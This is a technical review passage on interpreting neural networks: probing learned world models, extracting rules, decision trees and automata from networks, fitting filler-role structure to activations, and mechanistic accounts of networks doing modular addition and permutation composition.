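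The R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it seems that the short-context network computes forces. By the formula above, the force is roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions. The network receives two of them and predicts the third, so a linear probe might find the force in any such network that predicts well, whether or not it computes the force first. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the represented forces or repeat the fine-tuning tests. They also gave every orbit the same value of *GM*. In the original experiment the star's mass varied, and a network can't infer it from two positions, so a context of two would not have been enough.

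The long-context network's ellipses also describe the orbits correctly. Given *GM*, the ellipse and the planet's position and direction of travel along it determine the planet's velocity and the force on it. Both networks could therefore represent the same state, but with different facts about it easy to read.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated the force test with the same tokens and a transformer of about the same size, trained on much less data. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.337 with plain next-token training. The best of nine versions reached 0.544, in a single training run. It used positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its representation of a planet would change as the planet moved.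 Better prediction again did not bring better transfer, as another version predicted orbits more accurately but did worse on forces.

These scores are low for such an easy question. The force on a planet points straight at its star, whatever the masses, so its direction depends only on the positions of the two bodies, which the networks receive as input.

### Missing or unused?

A network may transfer poorly because it never represented the relevant state, or because fine-tuning didn't use the representation. Evidence from language models supports the second explanation. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* reports that fine-tuning can overlook a feature that a probe can decode if another feature that fits the examples is easier to extract. A network that represents the board accurately could therefore learn 100 random labels from something simpler, such as the last few moves.

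For Othello, this seems the better explanation. The original OthelloGPT has an internal board representation that linear probes can read and that affects its moves. In a retest by Garg, a linear probe closed 92% of the gap between a baseline that ignores flips and a perfect score. Vafa and colleagues used a different Othello transformer, but its large gains on the disc-counting tasks would be hard to explain if it had no board representation.

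The orbit network is a harder case. It must have had the information needed for the direction of the force, so its errors there look like a failure to use that information. It may well have lacked a force law, since it could predict orbits without one, and Liu and colleagues' networks did so more accurately with ellipses. But lacking a force law doesn't show that the network had no model of the orbits. Training on prediction alone also doesn't always leave out physical laws. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video models learned to reproduce such laws "to varying degrees".

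An independent measure of the model can help separate the two explanations. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied agents with purpose-built simulators and checked whether each simulator's predicted states matched the states the agent later inferred from what it saw. One agent, TD-MPC2, could balance a pole on a cart from images even though its simulator's predictions were almost worthless. Its performance dropped sharply when it had to plan with the simulator alone, without the parts that had learned the task, while agents with accurate simulators did as well as before. TD-MPC2 failed to transfer because it lacked a model, and its success at the original task had hidden this. Probes can miss this problem too. In a demonstration that added noise to a perfect simulator, they still read the current state perfectly while the agent's performance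 fell.

A comparable check for the orbit network would be to edit its representation of the planet's position after fine-tuning and see whether the predicted force then points from the new position toward the star. If it did, the network would be using that representation to predict force, and its remaining errors would come from the rule it applies. If it did not, but the same edit changed the predicted orbit, the network would have a usable representation of position that fine-tuning had not connected to force prediction.

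## Fitting automata, decision trees and symbolic structures to a network

Symbolic regression, which produced the five wrong force laws, is one way to turn a trained network into something people can read. Researchers began extracting if-then rules from small networks in the late 1980s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed the early methods, on the grounds that networks would not reach their full potential unless they could be explained. They judged extracted rules by four measures, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines as follows:

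- *Fidelity* is the share of test examples on which the rules agree with the network.
- *Accuracy* is the share on which the rules give the right answer.
- *Consistency* means that rules extracted after separate training runs classify the test examples alike.
- *Comprehensibility* depends on how many rules there are and how many conditions each one has.

Extracted rules can match a network and still be inaccurate on its task. For example, if the task is to accept strings with an even number of 1s, but a badly trained network accepts any string that ends in 0, then the rule "accept strings that end in 0" has perfect fidelity but poor accuracy.

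| String | Right answer | Network | Rule "ends in 0" | Rule "even number of 1s" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 01 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 10 | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| 11 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| **Fidelity** | | | 100% | 50% |
| **Accuracy** | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The rules and the network can differ in accuracy only on examples where they disagree, so

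|accuracy of rules − accuracy of network| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

Rules with perfect fidelity make the same predictions as the network, so they have exactly its accuracy. Zhou concludes that researchers had confused two goals, and that they should ignore fidelity if they want an accurate and readable model of the domain, and ignore accuracy if they want to know how the network behaves.

### Growing a tree by questioning the network

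A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to it. Algorithms that learn trees directly from data run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because only a few examples reach each test there. Craven and Shavlik's 1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* avoids this problem by using the trained network to label as many new examples as needed. Its algorithm, TREPAN, uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

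TREPAN always expands the node where it can gain the most fidelity to the network. It scores each node by multiplying the share of examples that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that receives 10% of examples, with disagreement on half of them, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it before a node that receives 40%, with disagreement on a tenth, which scores 0.04. A node can test whether at least two of three conditions are true, which would take several single-condition tests to express.

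Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on medical records, two kinds of DNA sequence and votes in the US Congress. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns decision trees from the data alone.

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree (C4.5 → TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 → 11.8 |
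| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 → 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 → 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 → 11.2 |

The extracted trees were smaller and more accurate than the C4.5 trees, although the accuracy gain on promoters wasn't statistically significant. So training a network first can help produce a readable model of the domain.

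The trees are less reliable as descriptions of the network. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed about 14.3% of the sequences, but the network was only 3.0 points more accurate. Because there are only two classes, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree, and the tree was right in about 40% of those cases. TREPAN also generates new examples by choosing each feature's value separately, so some of its invented patients may combine features that never occur together, and the tree may use some of its questions to classify them.

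TREPAN uses only the network's answers. Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work just as well on a classifier that isn't a neural network, which also means that the tree can't reveal how a network reaches its answers. (Later researchers have fitted trees to single neurons inside a network.)

### Dividing up the state space

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) examined these vectors and noticed that they tend to form clusters. They proposed that each cluster corresponds to a state of a finite automaton.

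To extract the automaton, they divided the range of each neuron into *q* equal intervals, which splits the state space of a network with *N* neurons into *q*ᴺ cells, or 256 for eight neurons and two intervals. Starting from the network's initial vector, they fed in each symbol of the alphabet and noted which cell the network moved to. They made each new cell a state of the automaton and repeated the process from there. When the network moved to a cell they had already seen, they only added an arrow to it. Once they had followed every arrow, they used a standard procedure to merge states that behaved identically.

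Different values of *q* can give different automata from the same network, and several of these may fit all the training data. Omlin and Giles looked for the smallest *q* whose automaton did. Letting one vector stand for a whole cell is also risky, because nearby vectors may move far apart as the network reads more symbols.

After training on 1,000 strings, the networks misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols but about 4.6% of strings of 100 or 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles attribute this to internal states that become less stable as strings get longer. An automaton's states can't drift, so an extracted automaton can be more accurate than its network, though it then matches the network's behaviour less closely. Zhou notes that many researchers had found extracted rules that generalised better than the networks they came from.

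### Learning an automaton by asking questions

L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question, so it needs no access to a network's internal state. In a *membership query*, it asks whether the language contains a given string. In an *equivalence query*, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher replies with a counterexample. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains, L* gradually works out the groups of equivalent histories in the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which are the states of the smallest possible automaton.

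L* records the answers in an *observation table*, with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each ending. It treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state until a new ending produces different answers for them.

Take the language of strings with an even number of 1s. The only ending at first is the empty one, so L* asks about the beginnings themselves. The teacher accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1. The row for 1 is new, so L* adds a second state and asks where each symbol leads from there. The teacher rejects 10 and accepts 11. Every row now matches one of the two states, and L* proposes this automaton after five membership queries:

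| State | Verdict | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | accept | Even | Odd |
| Odd | reject | Odd | Even |

This automaton is correct for the language, and a teacher that knew the language would confirm it. But suppose the teacher is a network that was trained only on strings with at most two 1s and counts only up to two, so it accepts every string with two or more. It gives the same five answers, so L* proposes the same automaton. The shortest counterexample is 111, which the automaton rejects and the network accepts.

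L* had treated 11 and the empty string as the same state. The counterexample shows that the ending 1 separates them, because the network accepts 111 but rejects 1. L* therefore adds a column for that ending.

| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| 0 | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | accept |
| 10 | reject | accept |
| 11 | accept | **accept** |
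| 110 | accept | accept |
| 111 | accept | accept |

The row for 11 no longer matches either of the earlier states, so it becomes a third state, an accepting one that no symbol leads out of. The new automaton has perfect fidelity to the network but doesn't recognize the correct language. Both the network and the automaton would have scored 100% on a test set with at most two 1s per string.

### Errors behind perfect test scores

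In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used trained recurrent networks as teachers for L*. Membership queries are easy to answer because the network classifies any string it receives. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can compare an automaton and a network on every string.

Weiss and colleagues approximated these queries with a second, cruder automaton, built by grouping the network's vectors into cells, much as Omlin and Giles had done. They began with all the vectors in a single cell. Whenever this automaton and the one from L* disagreed about a string, they ran the string through the network. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample. If the cruder one was wrong, they split one of its cells in two. Every counterexample is therefore a string on which L*'s automaton and the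 network disagree, but the two automata may agree with each other and still both differ from the network.

This method recovered exactly the language the network had trained on in 36 of 54 trials with randomly chosen languages. By contrast, dividing each neuron's range into two intervals gave even the smallest networks 2⁵⁰ cells, and that method often produced more than 60,000 states and was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

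They then examined a network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction showed that it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. The incorrect addresses in the training and test data were slightly altered versions of correct ones, so the data probably contained few strings like these. Weiss and colleagues found such errors, which they call "annoyingly frequent", in many networks with perfect scores.

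The extraction never produced a good description of the email network. After nearly three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The extraction later ran out of time. The counterexamples were still useful, because one can check each of them against the definition of an email address without trusting the automaton.

Another network had learned to recognise balanced brackets mixed with letters. Each automaton that L* produced was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The last automaton that described balanced brackets was correct to a depth of eight. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the depth reached only two, and fidelity on the training strings was 87.12%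 instead of 99.98%.

### Transformers and nested structure

A transformer has no single running vector to divide into cells, because attention can return to every earlier token. L* still works, since it needs only the network's answers to queries. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies it to transformers to extract Moore machines, which are automata that give an output in every state. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a different method that approximates a transformer by an automaton with continuous states and then converts that into a finite one.

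The size of the automaton is a more basic problem. L* takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number may be far too large. Recognizing brackets nested to any depth takes infinitely many states. Even when the depth is limited, the number of states can grow exponentially with depth, as *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows for one class of grammars that a deep transformer can process level by level. For Othello, L* would need a separate state for each distinct set of continuations that a position can allow.

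A large vocabulary adds to the computation, because L* has to try every symbol from every state. With 100 states and 50,000 tokens, that means five million rows. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle very large or infinite alphabets by learning from recorded runs of the network instead of queries. But without queries, the method can't look for errors outside the recorded data.

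A grammar can describe nesting much more compactly than an automaton. Two rules are enough for balanced brackets: the empty string is balanced, and so is "(", a balanced string, ")" and another balanced string. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extracted grammars of this kind from a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. They replaced equivalence queries with random samples. If the *i*th proposed grammar agrees with the network on

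*n* = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

random examples, they accept it. The chance of ever accepting a proposal that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such examples is then at most δ. With both set to 0.05, the first proposal needs 74 examples. The guarantee covers only the distribution that the samples come from, which may be very different from the strings the network meets in use.

An earlier version of the method extracted exactly the two correct rules after 136 queries. That version never queries the network on strings with mismatched brackets and records them as rejected, because no grammar of the kind it searches for could accept them. When da Silva and Yovine tested the network on such strings, it accepted them in 9,535 of 12,001 queries, with surplus opening and closing brackets about equally common. The full description had 53 states instead of 2 and took 13,594 queries. A second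 transformer trained on the same task rejected every non-empty string they tried.

The two-rule grammar had perfect fidelity on well-formed strings, and anyone who saw only those rules would have concluded that the network had learned what balanced brackets are. A fidelity score therefore means little without a list of the inputs used to measure it. Covering more inputs took a hundred times as many queries and produced a description that is much harder to read.

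### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

An automaton could agree with a network on every string and still misdescribe how the network works. L* always builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers to its queries, so two networks that behave the same way yield the same automaton. For example, it would produce the same automaton for a network that keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far is even and for one that counts all the 1s at the end and checks whether the total is even.

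Some trained models work differently from the obvious automaton for their task. An automaton that tracks rearranged objects would update their order after each move, but the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained seemed to combine moves before applying them. Evidence about how a model computes its answers has to come from its activations.

### Fillers and roles

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test whether activations have the structure of a symbolic arrangement. Their method, DISCOVER, describes an input as a set of *fillers*, such as letters or words, each in a *role*, such as "first" or "subject". Every filler has a vector **f** and every role has a vector **r**. The hypothesis is that the network's activation vector is close to

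**W**(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and **W** and **b** stretch, rotate and shift the result. For example, if A is 1, B is 2, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then AB becomes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2) and BA becomes (2, 1), whereas without roles both would add up to 3.

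Lee and colleagues used the same mathematics in their probe for OthelloGPT, with squares as roles and the contents of each square as fillers. Their probe only reads the board from the activations, whereas DISCOVER builds a replacement for the whole vector.

McCoy and colleagues first applied it to recurrent networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. One half of each network, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector, and the other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector. They trained ten copies, all of which reversed every test list correctly. They then proceeded as follows:

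1. Choose a scheme that assigns a role to each letter.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, **W** and **b** until the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
3. Give the formula's output for new lists to the original decoder, and count how often it produces the whole reversed list.

The table shows the roles that five schemes assign in the list Q M Z C.

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Result |
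|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From both ends | 1st, 4th from last | 2nd, 3rd from last | 3rd, 2nd from last | 4th, last | at least 99.98% in every copy |
| From the right | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last | nearly as good |
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | poor |
| Neighbouring letters | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | worse than both ends |
| No positions | present | present | present | present | poor |

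Having more numbers to adjust doesn't fully explain a scheme's success, because the neighbour scheme has 729 roles and the scheme that counts from both ends has only 21. The decoder also doesn't work with every plausible encoding of a list, since left-to-right positions failed. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, the scheme without positions worked well.

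However, a richer scheme can always reproduce a simpler one. The high score for counting from both ends therefore shows that the formula captures enough information for the decoder to work, but not that the network encodes both positions.

A formula could also fit by storing a separate, unrelated vector for every pair of letter and position. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that this would take far too many vectors for language. McCoy and colleagues tested for this possibility by leaving some pairs, such as C in third place, out of DISCOVER's training and then testing it on lists that contained them. If the pairs were unrelated, the best strategy for a list with three unfamiliar pairs would be to place the three leftover letters at random, which succeeds one time in six. DISCOVER did clearly better than such guessing for nearly every network they studied.

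### Language models

They next tried seven language models with open weights, using the activations at the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from those activations, then replaced the activations with DISCOVER's approximations. The decoder still reconstructed sentences like "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. For more complicated sentences, approximations with roles based on word order worked much better than those with roles based on grammar.

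The decoder often reconstructed complicated sentences better from the approximations than from the real activations. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the activations and 96% from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has the symbolic structure in a noisy form, and that DISCOVER removes the noise. This is plausible, but it would make the formula a cleaned-up version of the network, not a faithful copy. Results from a separate decoder also can't show that the language model itself uses the structure.

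They therefore ran GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, replacing its activations for the variable part of the input with DISCOVER's approximations at every layer. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. They also edited individual parts of the formula. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

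The edits are good evidence that GPT-OSS uses this structure in these tasks. The replacement scores are harder to interpret because McCoy and colleagues counted correct answers, which the 1995 survey calls accuracy, rather than agreement with the unmodified model, which it calls fidelity. The two measures are the same when a network is always right, as with list reversal. But GPT-OSS solved only 76% of the logic problems, so an approximation that also scored 76% could fail on entirely different problems and agree with the model on as few as 52%.

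The researchers also supplied much of the analysis themselves. For example, one role in the programming task is "second letter in the list that is the value of the variable x", and a program they wrote works out which letter that is. DISCOVER shows that the activations reflect the result, but not how GPT-OSS computes it. Someone also has to guess suitable roles for each new task, and analysing this one model on six narrow tasks took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

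The formula may also be more general than the network. It gives a vector for every word in every position, including combinations absent from the network's training data. Earlier studies found that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may build the symbolic structure only for combinations that appeared in training. If so, the formula would only partly describe the network.

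## Algorithms and rules found inside networks

McCoy and colleagues' formula describes what a network's activations contain, but not the steps that produce them. Researchers have worked out such steps almost completely for some small networks that do arithmetic. For OthelloGPT they have found only parts of the computation, mostly narrow rules that single neurons follow.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer the rest correctly.

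It does this by placing the numbers around circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *n* sits at the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a sum that passes 113 wraps round automatically. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it needs the standard identities for adding angles:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

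sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The attention and feed-forward steps compute these values. The output map then scores every candidate answer *c*:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

The score is 1 when *c* is correct and lower otherwise. For each *c*, cos *wc* and sin *wc* are constants, so this step takes only a weighted sum.

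On the circle with *k* = 14, for example, 70 is at 242.1° (cosine −0.468, sine −0.884) and 60 is at 156.1° (cosine −0.914, sine 0.405). The identities give a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62 for 70 + 60, which corresponds to 38.2°, the angle of 17.

One circle alone would barely distinguish 17 from 9 and 25, which sit only 3.2° away. The network mainly uses five frequencies. The table shows the scores of three candidates at each frequency, and their totals if all five count equally.

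| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No other wrong answer has a higher total than 33, so the correct answer wins easily.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and measured its loss, the prediction error that training minimises. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

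| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in a single frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the outputs | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only ten directions in the feed-forward activations (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs also clearly worsened the network's performance, while removing any other frequency did not. This is unusually strong evidence because the description identifies both parts that are nearly sufficient for the network's performance and parts that are necessary for it.

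The description doesn't match the network exactly, though. Removing everything the description leaves out improves the network's performance, so the omitted parts must interfere slightly. The formulas for the neurons are also approximate fits. They describe the neurons' output but don't explain how neurons that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero produce products of cosines.

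Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that did not show up in the network's accuracy. The network soon got all its training pairs right, but it failed on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the network's performance on its training pairs depended on the five frequencies. They found that the circular method had been forming since about pass 1,400, although the network's answers at pass 9,000 would still have suggested that it had only memorised examples.

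### Other ways to add

A complete description of one network may not fit another network that has learned the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They held the attention weights constant in some of the networks, which makes it harder to multiply the two inputs. They concluded that these networks used a method they call the *pizza*, which differs from the *clock*, their name for the method based on adding angles.

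A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The part in brackets depends only on *a* + *b*, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, which is like finding the slice of pizza it lies in. The two methods give slightly different scores:

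clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network therefore has trouble with numbers that lie opposite each other on a circle and needs other circles to compensate.

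Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas by keeping only one circle at a time in the input. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula 75%. That network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded both of Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined the inputs to neurons that share a frequency. In a clock network, these inputs should form a ring of points, but in both networks they formed a filled disc, the shape that averaging produces. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was thought to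 identify a pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

The disc is good evidence that both networks begin by averaging, and it undermines the idea that attention does the multiplying. But Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers. Their measure is 0 if the score depends only on the difference and approaches 1 if the difference doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other, so the networks' outputs differ, at least in degree. Both accounts include the circles, the few frequencies and the final cosine score, so the dispute leaves most of the original description unchanged.

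A more abstract description can cover all these networks. The *Chinese remainder theorem* implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number below 91. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks do something similar but approximate. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. In the sum above, frequency 14 barely separates 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. Frequency 35 rules out 25, and frequency 52 rules out 33.

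This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. A theorem by McCracken and colleagues implies that, for addition modulo 113, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments found this growth in all the designs they compared. But the account is abstract and leaves out details that matter for particular networks, so it doesn't predict that a pizza network will struggle with opposite numbers.

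Choosing the wrong variables can make a simple algorithm look complicated. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance comes from arranging the numbers in their usual order. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the networks use only a few frequencies, as networks trained on addition do. Failing to find a short description of a network is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

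### Two explanations of networks that combine rearrangements

The dispute over addition concerned networks with different designs, but researchers have also reached incompatible explanations of networks with the same design, trained on the same data. The task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, by carrying out the first and then the second. The 120 possible rearrangements form a *group*, as do the numbers under addition modulo 113.

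Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks turn each rearrangement *a* into a matrix ρ(*a*), multiply the matrices, and score each candidate *c* by

tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*)⁻¹).

Here tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when *c* is the correct answer. For addition, ρ(*a*) is the matrix that rotates a plane by the angle *wa*, and the formula becomes 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The clock would then be one case of an algorithm that works for every group. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two sets of scores calculated from this theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs.

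Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. They noticed that each neuron responds to only a few features of each rearrangement. In one of their examples, the first rearrangement moves object 5 to place *i*, and the second moves whatever is in place *j* to place 1. The neuron's input is

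2(*i* − *j*).

This is zero exactly when the two rearrangements together move object 5 to place 1. If *i* is greater than *j*, the neuron's output is positive, which rules out that result. If *i* is less than *j*, the neuron outputs zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to rule it out. There are 25 ways to pair an object with a place, and enough such checks leave only one possible answer.

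Stander and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the networks in ways that should improve or worsen their performance if the explanation is right. Reversing the sign of one rearrangement's contribution to the neurons cut accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. They also made every neuron output the absolute value of its input, so that one neuron could do the work of two. The average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, although the networks had never trained with such neurons. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this improvement.

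Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors among themselves, and the network has neurons for every pair of vectors in the set. This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one type of 4×4 matrix much more often than another. The common type shuffles five vectors, which takes 25 neurons, while the rarer type needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

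Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the checking explanation could not fit. The results were qualitatively the same. The interventions therefore couldn't distinguish a correct explanation of the algorithm from an incorrect one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues used a stricter method, introduced by Gross and colleagues in 2024, to compare the explanations. Under this method, anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about it without trying every input. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that take a network and an explanation of it and calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach.

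The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of rearrangements, it calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the best wrong answer's in this network. It then uses the real network's weights to calculate a limit on how much smaller that lead could be in the real network. If the lead is 10 points and the limit is 6, the real network must also give the correct answer. If the limit is 12, the program can't guarantee anything for that pair. A false explanation can't raise the guarantee, because the program checks it against the weights.

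A good explanation should give a high guarantee and save time. In Wu and colleagues' idealised network, the correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair, so the program has to calculate that margin only once. The table shows averages for 100 networks.

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Stander and colleagues' explanation | 0% | – |
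| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks differed from their explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks without such differences. All 100 networks gave the right answers, so accuracy could not be used to identify the ones that the explanation fitted.

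A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, and it covers every possible input, whereas a fidelity score covers only the inputs tested. A guarantee of zero is much less informative. Stander and colleagues' account leaves many of the weights open, and the program has to use the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves open. A different proof based on the same account might have given a higher guarantee. The method therefore measures how complete a description is, and a true but partial description gets a low guarantee.

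### Rules in OthelloGPT's neurons

Descriptions of OthelloGPT are still partial in this sense. The model has 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer, and its task has far too many inputs to check one by one. Researchers have made the most progress by looking for neurons that follow readable rules.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes an early example, a neuron in one of the network's first layers. If a player has just moved to a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of b4, c4 and d4 towards that player's colour. This is often right, because if the move trapped opposing discs on b4 and c4 against the player's own disc on d4, all three squares now hold the player's discs.

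But the rule applies regardless of whose discs they are. Suppose the move to a4 was legal only because it trapped a disc on a diagonal, while b4 and c4 hold opposing discs and d4 is empty. Nothing in that row changes colour, but the neuron still shifts all three squares. Other neurons must then correct this for the network to represent the board correctly.

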